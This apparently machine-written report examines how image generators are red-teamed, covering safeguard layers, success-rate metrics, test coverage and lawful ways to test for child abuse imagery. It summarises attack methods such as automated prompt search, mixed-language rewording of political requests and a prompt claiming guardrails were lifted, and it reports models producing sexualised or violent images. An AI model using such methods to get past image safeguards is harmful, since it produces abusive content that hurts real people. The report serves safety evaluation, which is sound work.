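# Red teaming standards for image generation models

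## How image generators are built, guarded and attacked

An image generator is a machine-learning system that produces pictures from a written request, an uploaded picture or both. Developers of commercial generators, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT Images and Google with Nano Banana, forbid some kinds of picture, including child sexual abuse material (CSAM), non-consensual intimate imagery of real people (NCII) and graphic violence. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make such a system produce prohibited output, to find and measure its weaknesses. The term comes from cybersecurity, where, according to *Prompting4Debugging* (2023), testers search a system for vulnerabilities so that its owner can strengthen it. In an image generator, they test the safeguards, meaning all the measures intended to prevent prohibited images: checks on the prompt, the training of the model, checks on the image,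 and monitoring of users.

### From prompt to image

Most published red teaming has used diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. A text encoder first converts the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers that place phrases with related meanings close together. A random-number generator produces a field of pure noise, determined by a starting number called the seed. The model then estimates how much of that field is noise, subtracts a little, and repeats the process on the result. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) explains that removing all the noise at once is too hard. The model therefore takes many small steps, commonly about 50.

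The prompt acts at every step. The model estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + *s* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Developers typically set *s*, the guidance scale, between 0 and 20. At 1, the formula returns the model's plain estimate with the prompt, and higher values make the image follow the prompt more closely. A latent diffusion model does all this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

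The seed matters to a tester because the same prompt gives a different picture with another seed. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) ran one harmless prompt about a well-known politician 15 times with different seeds through Stable Diffusion, a model that Stability AI released to the public in August 2022. The model's safety filter blocked 8 of the 15 images. A single run could not have shown that the filter blocks this prompt only some of the time.

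Older chatbots made images by writing a prompt and passing it to a separate diffusion model. Newer ones generate images "natively", using a generator built into the chatbot's own model or closely tied to it. A native generator may produce the picture piece by piece, as a language model produces words, use a diffusion stage, or combine the two. OpenAI's system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release) do not give the architecture of its 2026 image models. *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that users of ChatGPT's first native generator found it much better than older generators at interpreting requests, transforming pictures and rendering text. Uploaded photographs can also shape the result, as can a live web search in OpenAI's more recent "thinking" mode. A test that sends isolated text prompts therefore covers only part of such a product.

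### One request, several checks

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes how ChatGPT handles a request such as a forbidden edit to a photograph of a real person. Before the request reaches the image model, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policy, and the system refuses if it finds a violation. A second model, trained to reason about content rules and the intent of prompts, then checks the text and the photograph. OpenAI also analyses the two together, since an ordinary photograph and mild wording can combine into a malicious edit. If the request passes, the image model makes the picture, and the second model checks it before the user sees it. OpenAI continues monitoring afterwards and, for instance, sometimes suspends an account when it detects a continuing pattern of biological misuse.

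The image model's training is also a safeguard. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) lists it with prompt classifiers and output moderation as standard in current commercial systems. OpenAI trained its thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports how many violations each safety layer catches. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to provoke violations and generated images from them. An automated grader marked the violations by consensus over ten judgements, and OpenAI then counted which layers would have stopped each one. In standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images broke the rules. The image check caught 598 of these, and the prompt check caught 529, including only 60 that the image check had missed. Both checks missed the remaining 27.

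In thinking mode the model produced far fewer violations, 464 in 6,944 images, but the checks caught a smaller share of them and missed 58. The missed violations were about 0.8 percent of all images in thinking mode, close to the 0.9 percent in the other mode. Training may remove the blatant violations and leave those that are also hard for a checker to detect, though OpenAI does not offer this explanation. OpenAI produced these figures for its own model, using its own grader.

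Safeguards can belong to a product rather than to the model behind it. AI Forensics, a research organisation, studied about 20,000 images that xAI's chatbot Grok generated on the social network X around New Year 2026, and found people in minimal attire in roughly half. By mid-January the share had fallen below 10 percent, according to the organisation's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), but Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit images than X did. A test result for Grok is therefore of little use unless the tester states the date and whether they used X, the website or the app.

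### What survives a download

Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. When a user runs the model on their own machine, the provider's prompt checks, upload checks, monitoring and account suspensions no longer apply, because they run on the provider's servers.

A downloadable image generator may come with a filter for finished images, but the filter is usually separate code. Rando and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion's developers added theirs this way three days before the public release. Soon afterwards, Schramowski and colleagues tried the image generator on the website Lexica with examples they knew the filter would withhold, and the site produced the images, apparently without restriction. Their own safeguard, Safe Latent Diffusion, adds a third noise estimate to the formula above, based on a description of unwanted content, and steers the picture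 away from that content. It works during generation and doesn't change the weights, so a user can run the model without it, just as they can without the filter.

A model's weights carry only the effects of training. Developers can filter the training data, or they can use concept erasure, which changes a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. Filtering is only partly effective. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a short prompt naming Japan produced nude images more than 75 percent of the time, compared with an average of 35 percent across 50 countries. The developers of version 2.0 removed sexual material from the image model's training data, and Schramowski and colleagues found that this reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

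Users can also train a downloaded model further, often by making a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that lets the model produce things it was not trained to produce. Researchers at Stanford and Indiana University examined requests on Civitai, a marketplace for such files, and found that 86 percent of requests for deepfakes involved LoRAs, according to *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*, a February 2026 report in the trade publication Biometric Update. The study had not yet been peer reviewed, and the researchers finished it before Civitai widened its deepfake ban in May 2025. It is evidence of demand for retraining, but it does not measure how well any safeguard resists retraining.

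### Access, adaptation and the success rate

Black-box testers can only send requests and look at the outputs. White-box testers can also read the model's weights and its gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the model's behaviour. *SteerDiff* (2024) makes the usual distinction between black-box attacks, which tend to reword prohibited content to evade detection, and white-box attacks, which exploit the model's internals. An outsider cannot run a white-box attack on a closed commercial service, so *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) calls the need for white-box access the main weakness of the Prompting4Debugging tool. This objection does not apply to open-weight models, because every attacker has white-box access to them.

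Red-teaming methods also differ in whether they adapt to the system being tested. A static test set uses the same prompts for every system, which makes comparison easy. OpenAI used one for Images 2.5. An adaptive attack changes in response to the system it is testing. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early black-box example that Amazon researchers built. A language model wrote a prompt, the target generated an image, and two classifiers scored the image. The score determined whether the prompt would serve as an example for the next round. Each run had an attack budget (the number of requests or amount of computation an attack may use) of 1,000 rounds.

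The most effective version succeeded with 85.2 percent of its prompts against Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 33.6 percent for a method that selected its examples once and never updated them. The models are old and these rates do not apply to current commercial systems, but the gap between the two methods on the same target is still informative. Only 57.1 percent of the prompts in the better attack were unique, so some of its successes may be repeats.

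Figures like these are attack success rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that yield a prohibited image:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a tester writes 100 prompts, ten for each of ten prohibited scenes, and generates three images from every prompt. Twelve of the 300 images break the rules, and they come from 8 prompts that cover 5 of the scenes. The ASR can correctly be reported as 4 percent if each image is an attempt, 8 percent if each prompt is, or 50 percent if each scene is. Kharlapenko and colleagues, for example, count by prompt, and a prompt succeeds if any of its three images violates the rule.

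### The first tests, in 2022

In the autumn of 2022, Rando and colleagues examined the Stable Diffusion filter using its public source code. The filter converts each finished image into a vector and compares it with 17 stored vectors for prohibited concepts. If the image's vector is closer to any of them than a set threshold, the user gets a black square. If it matches any of three further vectors, for depictions of children, the filter applies stricter thresholds. The developers had published the vectors without the words used to make them, so the researchers ran lists of candidate words through the same encoder to find which ones produced matching vectors. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two.

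All 17 concerned sex and nudity. The filter had no check for violence or gore, including violence against children, and developers who built products on it could not have learned this from its documentation. Rando and colleagues drew on computer security to recommend that developers document their safeguards, keep a public record of known failures, and name a contact for people who find new ones.

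Schramowski and colleagues built a shared test, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), from 4,703 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion. The prompts fall into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The team generated ten images from each prompt, and two classifiers marked 39 percent of those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 as inappropriate. A standard toxicity detector flagged only 1.5 percent of the prompts, so a list of forbidden words would have blocked very few of them.

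Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting reduced the 39 percent figure to 9 percent. The researchers estimated that the classifiers' false alarm rate was also about 9 percent, so the remainder could be largely measurement error. I2P is also a static set of prompts collected from ordinary use. The prompts weren't designed to defeat a safeguard, so a low score on I2P is weak evidence that a safeguard would withstand a determined attacker.

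### No agreed minimum

Four years later the field has many more tests. In October 2026, however, Dmitrii Kharlapenko, a research engineer at the AI security company White Circle, warned that safety tests of image generators lack agreed minimum standards for measuring such weaknesses, the news site Infobae reported. White Circle sells safety services and stands to gain if governments require independent evaluations, as its founder, Denis Shilov, wants. Developers also have a conflict of interest, since they evaluate the products they sell.

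A dispute over ChatGPT Images 2.5 illustrates the problem. On its fixed set of prompts, OpenAI found that the larger 2.5 model let through a prohibited image for 1.09 percent of prompts, against 1.64 percent for version 2.0, a difference too small to be statistically significant. White Circle tested the new version as well and called it considerably easier to bypass than its predecessor, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, a Swiss news report that gives no success rates for the comparison. Both claims could be true, because a product can hold steady against a fixed list and still give way to an attack that adapts. Without common rules for the test, an outsider cannot tell. A standard would have to settle at least these questions:

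- Which harms, languages, kinds of input and product features must a test reach?
- How can anyone test for CSAM when making the image is itself a crime in many countries?
- Who or what judges the images, and how often is that judge wrong?
- What access and what attack budget must the testers have, and must their attack adapt to the system?
- What counts as an attempt, and how much uncertainty surrounds the resulting rate?
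- How many acceptable requests do the safeguards block along the way?
- If a developer claims to have erased a concept, is it gone from the model or merely blocked on the usual routes, and what else did the erasure damage?
- Who runs the test, who pays for it, and what must they publish so that somebody else can check the result?

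## Which harms, inputs and product features a test must cover

Coverage is the range of harms, inputs, languages, users and product features that a test includes. A tester can plan it as a grid in which each cell combines one item from each of these five categories. One cell might be a request for sexual content made in Spanish, with an uploaded photograph, by a person with no technical skill using a chatbot's thinking mode. Another might be a request for the same content made in English, with text alone.

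Testing every combination of nine categories of harm, three types of input (text, an uploaded photograph, and an edit made over several turns of conversation), ten languages, three types of user and two modes would mean covering 9 × 3 × 10 × 3 × 2 = 1,620 combinations. OpenAI generated 3,112 images when it tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 in standard mode, which would be fewer than two for each combination. Nobody tests them all, so readers need to know which combinations a result comes from.

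A model that does well on one kind of harm may do badly on another. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on 14 kinds of harm, generating two images per prompt and counting a success if either showed the harm. PixArt-alpha produced explicit pornography for 20.8 percent of the relevant prompts, the lowest rate of the eight, so a test limited to pornography would have ranked it safest. But it produced terrifying images for 94.6 percent of the relevant prompts, the second-highest rate.

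### What the prompt sets contain

Most testers take their harm categories from a published taxonomy and its prompt set. I2P, the 2022 collection of prompts from ordinary users, has seven categories, none of which concerns politics, copyright or privacy.

*T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has a broader taxonomy, based on recent regulations and the policies of five companies. It covers three domains (toxicity, privacy and fairness), divided into 12 tasks and 44 categories. The researchers collected about 70,000 prompts, but the test uses 2,669. Most toxicity and privacy tasks have about 300 prompts each, but the identity documents task has only 50. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have barely explored misinformation, including deepfakes.

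Fairness needs a different kind of measurement, because one picture of one person cannot show a bias. Li and colleagues generate people from neutral descriptions, sort them into groups by gender, age or race, and calculate:

unfairness = 1 − *H* ÷ log *n*

Here *n* is the number of groups and *H* is the entropy, which measures how evenly the images are spread across them. The result is 0 if every group appears equally often and 1 if every image shows the same group. An attack success rate does not measure this spread, so a tester has to report fairness cells separately.

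The models that Li and colleagues tested also ranked differently across domains, which a single overall score would have hidden. Stable Diffusion 3 portrayed race more evenly than any other model, with a score of 0.204, but had the worst privacy result, with only 34 percent of its images judged safe. Show-o had the best privacy result, 74.2 percent, but a mediocre 54.9 percent on toxicity.

Zhang and colleagues' own taxonomy has six main categories. It adds copyright and politics to the usual sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content, but has no separate category for hate or self-harm. OpenAI reports results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in nine policy categories. The table compares the four schemes.

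| Harm | I2P | T2ISafety | T2I-RiskyPrompt | OpenAI, Images 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Violence or gore | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hate | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Self-harm | yes | subcategory | no | yes |
| Illegal activity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Politics or public figures | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Copyright or trademarks | no | yes | yes | no |
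| Identity documents | no | yes | no | no |
| Unequal portrayal of groups | no | yes | no | no |
| Intimate images of private people | no | no | no | within "other" |
| Dangerous instructions | no | no | no | separate biology and cyber tests |

OpenAI's "other" category combines religious satire, jailbreak attempts, requests based on an image, and fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. The larger 2.5 model let through a prohibited image for 1.64 percent of these prompts. Readers can't work out from that figure how often the product makes an intimate deepfake, because it covers the whole category. OpenAI also runs extra evaluations concerning minors, but its system card gives no results for them.

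Even a long list of harm categories leaves out severity. According to *InGuard* (2026), existing prompt sets record which risks a prompt carries and how often it produces them, but not how serious each one is, so a bloodied hand and a scene of torture can each count as one violent image.

How researchers select prompts also limits coverage. Zhang and colleagues cut their set from 12,251 prompts to 6,432, partly by discarding those that did not produce the intended content on two open models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. In their comparison, the remaining prompts yielded risky images about 74 percent of the time, against 32 percent for I2P. A refusal is therefore more informative, because the tester knows that the prompt can produce a violation. But the selection also removes any harm that those two models could not draw, including harms that a later model may draw easily. It may also distort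 the ranking. Stable Diffusion 3 was the riskiest of the eight models, at 92.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high scores of such models to their greater ability, but they had selected the prompts partly for working on Stable Diffusion 3.

### Requests that look harmless

*Adversarial Nibbler*, a Google project, asked members of the public to write harmless-looking prompts that produced unsafe images, whereas many tests assume the user wants a prohibited picture. *ART* (2024) says the project found risks that other methods had missed, but that crowdsourcing is expensive and exposes participants to distressing material, and that evaluators from different cultures disagree about what is harmful.

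*ART* describes an automated alternative. The researchers collected 15,607 pairs of safe prompts and unsafe images from the website Lexica and used them to train two models. One writes a prompt for a chosen category of harm, and the other suggests a revision based on the resulting image. They repeat this for 50 rounds. Four text classifiers then discard any prompt that is itself offensive. The image model being tested generates five images from each remaining prompt, and the prompt counts as a success if at least one image is unsafe.

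On Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 88 percent of the prompts passed the text classifiers, and 56 percent of all prompts both passed and produced an unsafe image. The second rate ranged from 49 percent for sexual content to 73 percent for violence. The researchers had switched off all filters, so these rates describe the model alone. They also don't show how often ordinary users get unsafe images, because *ART* searches for safe-looking prompts that produce them. A better estimate comes from ordinary photograph captions, about 6 percent of which produced a flagged image, though the researchers attributed much of that to oversensitive image classifiers.

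*ART* also takes its seven categories from I2P, so it tests for accidents only where I2P's compilers expected harm. People can notice kinds of failure that nobody has listed. A sensible test would use people to look for new kinds of failure and a program to produce many examples of each.

In a more recent case, the request named no subject. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a syndicated BBC story from June 2026, reports that the security company Mindgard slightly altered a prompt that people were sharing for fun. ChatGPT responded with pictures that included a bound and gagged woman and a dead woman covered in blood. According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published in July, the request also told the model that its guardrails had been lifted. This makes it hard to accept the Mindgard founder's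 description of the wording as "perfectly innocent-looking", and a moderately strict prompt check could have caught the request.

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI traced part of the problem to requests that mention an attached image that isn't there, and said it was working on having ChatGPT ask for the missing file. A tester who lists only "text" and "photograph" as inputs would not think to try this. Missing, corrupted and contradictory attachments therefore need their own cells.

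Mindgard, which sells red-teaming services, had ordinary black-box access. Neither account gives the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Mindgard later said the same prompt worked on xAI's Grok, but Grok repeatedly refused when journalists tried it. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. That may be true, but without a count nobody can tell whether the safeguard fails half the time or once in a thousand attempts.

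### One request in another language

In *PC²*, Choi, Seo and colleagues (2026) showed that a result can depend completely on language. They wrote 240 English prompts that place 36 real public figures in inflammatory scenes, such as a politician holding an extremist flag. In November 2025 they submitted the prompts to the web versions of three OpenAI chatbots, and the safeguards blocked every one.

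The researchers then expressed the same requests indirectly, in a mixture of languages. They counted a success only if the system produced an image, the image kept its political meaning, and a human annotator recognised the public figure. By that measure, 86 percent of the prompts succeeded on GPT-4o, 68 percent on GPT-5 and 76 percent on GPT-5.1, whereas a test in plain English alone would have found no failures.

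Adding languages at random would have found only part of the weakness, since the researchers succeeded only 25 to 32 percent of the time when they chose languages that way. They also tried three attacks on GPT-4o that other researchers had designed for sexual and violent images, using the 121 prompts that involve a symbol or gesture. The best of these attacks succeeded 8.3 percent of the time. The attacks disguise a request by replacing its details, which removes either the politician's identity or the political symbol. An attack that works well in one harm category can therefore be nearly useless in another, and its failure there is weak evidence of safety.

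Results also varied by country. On GPT-5.1, the method succeeded with 88.5 percent of prompts about British figures and 50 percent of those about German figures. The groups had only 26 and 40 prompts, respectively, so the exact gap is uncertain.

OpenAI has since replaced the image model that Choi and colleagues tested. OpenAI reports that the larger Images 2.5 model let through a prohibited image for 0.35 percent of political prompts. OpenAI doesn't break that figure down by language, so outsiders can't tell whether the weakness remains.

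A test of political images must also include requests the system should accept. Choi and colleagues reduced the 86 percent figure to 11 percent by translating the prompt before checking it and adding an image check that recognises political content. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* reports that a strict instruction to the system stopped the attack completely, but in some cases also blocked every harmless political request the researchers tried. Most existing prompt sets contain only risky prompts, according to *InGuard*, so they would not reveal this kind of over-refusal.

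### Photographs of real people

I2P, T2ISafety and T2I-RiskyPrompt contain only written prompts, so none of them tests whether someone can upload a photograph of a classmate or colleague and get an intimate image of that person. A written prompt can name a film star, but a model needs a photograph to reproduce the face of a private person who wasn't in its training data.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, describes a test of the nine leading models behind the image-editing "Spaces" on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Spaces are free demonstrations that run in a browser. The researchers gave each model the same AI-generated picture of a person and one direct request to undress them. Seven models complied, which is a minimum for how many would do so, because the researchers did not try to disguise the request.

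They also used a language model to review the source code of the most popular Spaces, up to 100 in each of 14 kinds of task. Only 3 percent showed any check on finished images, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures.

The researchers then published their own image-editing Spaces to find out what users ask for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Of these, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. About 95 percent of those people were women. Only 3.6 percent of requests involved recognisable individuals.

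These figures come from one week on one platform. A model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only some of its decisions. They could not tell how many of the people in the pictures were real. They regard 73 percent as a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces as sexual. However, a free tool with no visible rules may attract people turned away by stricter services, which would raise the percentage. Even so, the log suggests that a test built around celebrities and politicians misses most of the people at risk.

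A log of real requests can help a tester decide which cells matter, but frequency should not be the only guide. Of the sexual requests, 6.7 percent targeted a minor, or roughly 50 in a week. These requests are the most serious despite being a small share of the total, and in many countries a tester cannot lawfully generate images to test those cells.

In August 2026 AI Forensics followed up with a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce non-consensual intimate images, and ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces. A platform could use such a tool to check a very large number of apps for this one harm without having a person try each one.

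Even fewer results have been published on edits made over several turns. Each edit can be acceptable on its own and still lead to an unacceptable picture, which a test that starts afresh with every prompt would miss. ChatGPT Images 2.5 keeps more of a picture's details between edits than its predecessor and adds sketches, templates and shared prompts. OpenAI gives no separate results for any of these, or for uploaded photographs. Such results would be useful because, according to Capital FM, Mindgard had earlier obtained nude deepfakes from ChatGPT by swapping in the faces of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard then showed the BBC a new image made by a different method.

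### Pictures that carry instructions

Some images are dangerous because of the information in them. A classifier that looks for nudity or blood would let through a labelled diagram of how to make a toxin. This risk has grown as generators have become better at rendering text.

Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert examined the results and found that a limited number were accurate enough to be potentially helpful. In response, OpenAI applied its safeguards for models with high biological capability and wrote a biological-risk policy for images. It tested its image monitor on 772 such images and found it about as accurate as the equivalent monitor for text. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts, the share of results that the expert considered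 dangerous, or the monitor's error rates, so although the test shows that the risk exists, readers cannot tell how large it is.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI switched to existing biology and cybersecurity evaluations for language models. It told the image model to write its reasoning and final answer inside a picture, then graded the final answer. Neither version of the model reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability in either field, though OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. These evaluations are easier to repeat than an expert's opinion, but a model might do badly on them and still draw an accurate diagram from information it found online. A thorough test would include both the evaluations and expert review of the model's diagrams, with web search switched on for the diagrams.

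The cybersecurity test also shows that a risk can go untested because of an assumption. In April, OpenAI reasoned that an image model posed no meaningful cyber risk because it couldn't create and run code, but five months later it tested for that risk.

### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of cells in the test grid that contain at least one test. This share is easy to inflate. A tester who merges ten languages into "English" and "other" has far fewer cells to fill, and a cell with one prompt counts the same as a cell with a thousand. The figure means little unless the tester publishes the grid and the number of prompts in each cell.

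Another approach measures how varied the prompts are. *ART* compares the wording of each prompt with that of the others, and also converts the prompts into vectors and calculates how far apart they are. Either measure can reveal that a test set repeats one idea, but prompts with varied wording don't necessarily produce different kinds of failure. For example, a thousand very different prompts in English don't test any other language.

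A tester can also track how many new types of failure each additional batch of tests reveals. If the last few hundred tests have revealed nothing new, the search may be close to exhausting what it can find. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, puts a number on this:

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all failures seen

If a tester has recorded 200 failures, and ten types of failure have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 10 ÷ 200, or 5 percent. This estimate assumes that the next test resembles the previous ones. Choi and colleagues' 240 English prompts produced no failures, and another thousand of the same kind might have produced none either. They found the weakness only when they changed the form of the request. Measures calculated from past tests cannot prove that coverage is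 complete, because they contain no information about the kinds of test that nobody has tried.

### Breadth or depth on a fixed budget

A tester who can generate only a limited number of images must choose between covering many combinations of harm, input and product feature and testing each one many times. Suppose the tester can generate 3,000 images, and a safeguard fails 5 percent of the time for one of 1,000 combinations. If the tester generates three images for every combination, the chance of seeing at least one of those failures is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. If the tester generates 100 images for each of 30 combinations, the chance rises to more than 99 percent if the weak combination is among them, but the other 970 go untested.

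Small changes can also look important when a category has few test prompts. OpenAI's results for extremism are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, or a multiple of 39. If the set had 39 prompts, the improvement from 2.56 percent in Images 2.0 to zero in Images 2.5 is a difference of one image.

Very weak safeguards can be found with few requests. A single request was enough to show that seven of the nine editing models would undress a person, and a hundred more would have added little. It therefore makes sense to start with a few direct requests in as many cells as possible. Testers can reduce the number of tests at this stage by borrowing a technique from software testing and covering every pair of choices instead of every full combination. In the 1,620-cell grid above, pairing every category of harm with every language takes at least 90 tests, and a careful design can cover the other pairs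 in about the same number. The technique will miss a failure that depends on three conditions at once, such as a particular harm, in a particular language, requested through an uploaded photograph.

The rest of the budget should go to cells where a failure would do the most damage or where real users make the most attempts, even if the first requests there all failed. The result in such a cell depends on how hard the tester tries. For example, Choi and colleagues' prompts would have passed a quick check with a perfect score.

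## Testing for child sexual abuse material without making it

A tester who gets a model to produce CSAM even once may be committing a crime, because they have made an illegal image. As a result, this category has the least direct evidence, even though a failure in it would do the most damage.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and assesses child sexual abuse material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, according to the UK government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The factsheet reports a 26,385 percent increase over the previous year, which implies 13 videos in 2024. The IWF placed 65 percent of the AI-generated videos in the most severe of the UK's legal categories.

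Its other counts rise or fall depending on whether they measure reports or individual items. Reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025, according to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* (2025). Items in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086, but their share of all illegal items rose from 41 to 56 percent, so the total must have fallen from about 6,400 to about 5,500. None of these figures is a failure rate for a generator, because nobody knows how many attempts were made to produce the material.

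### What the law allows testers to do

US federal law on child sexual abuse material covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children, so a realistic test result can be as illegal as a photograph. In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (July 2026), the Tech Coalition, an industry association that works against online child abuse, recommends testing with lawful content and scenarios where direct testing isn't possible, and acknowledges that this limits what companies can learn. It also asks policymakers for "legal environments that enable clearly defined and robust safety testing", which suggests that it doesn't think its members have them. Runway, which makes image and video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it tests its models "to the extent legally permissible".

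Lawful testing can produce an illegal image by accident. Companies must report such images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for these reports, or to the relevant authority elsewhere. This duty does not permit them to generate such images deliberately. The Tech Coalition has written a standard template for telling NCMEC and the police that an image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim.

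British law forbids making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM. On 12 November 2025 the government proposed an exception for approved testers. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies either could not legally test whether a model could produce CSAM or faced significant legal risk if they tried. The bill before Parliament already let ministers authorise some tests for CSAM. Hanson's amendments extended this power to cover advice on grooming, extreme pornography and NCII.

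The proposal is now law as sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. The sections let the Secretary of State create a defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft. The Secretary of State must then authorise each tester. A company that generates CSAM in a test has no protection under these sections unless the regulations are in effect and it holds an authorisation.

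The regulations may impose conditions and fees, and may make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) argues that such details should be left to regulations because AI changes too quickly to fix them in an Act. Possible testers include AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The NSPCC, a children's charity, wanted the law to make testing compulsory, but the two sections do not require developers to test a model or let anyone else test it.

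The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force on 26 August 2026. The government says it is aimed at offenders and will not criminalise AI developers, but it could affect testers of open-weight models. One way to test such a model is to retrain it and see what it can then produce. A tester who did this for CSAM might be adapting a tool as the offence defines it. A tester charged with the offence could try to prove that they acted to prevent or investigate crime. The regulations could give authorised testers a clearer defence, since section 112 lists this offence.

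### Testing adult content and children separately

A tester without authorisation has to use substitutes. One substitute is to ask the model separately for lawful adult sexual content and for ordinary pictures of children, never for the two together. The tester infers that a model that cannot produce one of the two cannot produce CSAM.

Image generators routinely combine concepts that they learned from separate pictures. A model that has seen astronauts in some pictures and horses in others can draw an astronaut riding a horse, even if its training data contained no such scene. A model that has learned about adult sexual content and about children may be able to combine them in the same way, so learning the two from separate pictures does not make it safe.

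If a model can produce both ingredients, the tester has reason for concern but still doesn't know how often the model would combine them. The developer may have trained the model to refuse the combination, and the substitute test doesn't measure how well that training works.

A model that produces no adult sexual content is more reassuring, but how much more depends on how thoroughly testers tried to elicit it. A fixed list of direct requests could mislead, as plain English prompts did in Choi and colleagues' test of political images. A model that never produces explicit adult photographs could also still produce something illegal, because British law covers indecent images of children and some drawings.

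Thorn, a US non-profit that also sells detection software, addressed the combination problem in its Safety by Design principles, written with All Tech Is Human. Developers that adopt the principles commit to removing CSAM from their training data, stress-testing their models throughout development, and managing the risk of training on both depictions of children and adult sexual content. A developer can reduce that risk by excluding one of the two. Runway, for instance, screens its training data for sexual content involving adults as well as minors.

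### Checking the training data

A developer can check training data for known CSAM by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. NCMEC, the IWF and Thorn supply lists of hashes, so the developer doesn't have to hold the illegal images. Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has catalogued, so OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, also lists classifiers for detecting new material.

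A model that has never seen CSAM may still be able to make it by combining concepts learned from lawful images. Finding no CSAM in the training data is still valuable, because it is evidence that the developer did not train the model on pictures of real victims.

Removing all adult sexual content from the training data is a stronger measure, because it removes material a model could draw on to generate abuse imagery. But filtering may be incomplete, as it was for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and users of an open-weight model can add back what the developer removed. The UK government reports that offenders train off-the-shelf models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and that the IWF found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Checks of the original training data cannot detect this later training.

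### Testing the checks with the generator switched off

A developer can also send prohibited requests to the prompt check with no image model connected and count how many the check refuses. The test is safe because a missed request produces a log entry instead of an image.

From the prompt check alone, a tester can reasonably infer that the product will refuse whatever the check refuses, as long as the test uses the same check and settings as the public service. The requests that get through are much harder to interpret, because the model itself might refuse them or the image check might block the result. In OpenAI's April test of other kinds of violation, the image check caught most of what the prompt check had missed, so testing the prompt check alone would have made the product look worse than it was.

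The test can also make a product look better than it is if the list contains only obvious requests. It needs harmless requests too, because a check that refuses every mention of a child would otherwise get a perfect score while blocking birthday cards and school posters.

Outside testers cannot easily use this method because they cannot disconnect a live service's image generator. A request that gets past the safeguards could leave them in possession of an illegal image, so they need the developer to provide a version that makes no images. The results also don't apply to an open-weight model that a user runs without the provider's checks.

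### Using specialist classifiers

Some classifiers estimate whether an image is CSAM, even if it is on no hash list. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes one that the company developed with Thorn. The software converts an image into a list of numbers, deletes the original, and uses the numbers to calculate a confidence score between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* says the company runs Thorn's classifier on user uploads.

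Using a classifier does not make a direct test lawful, because the model must still generate an image for the classifier to score. The classifier only spares staff from having to look at the image. In a lawful test, classifiers are used to screen training data and to catch illegal images that other tests produce by accident.

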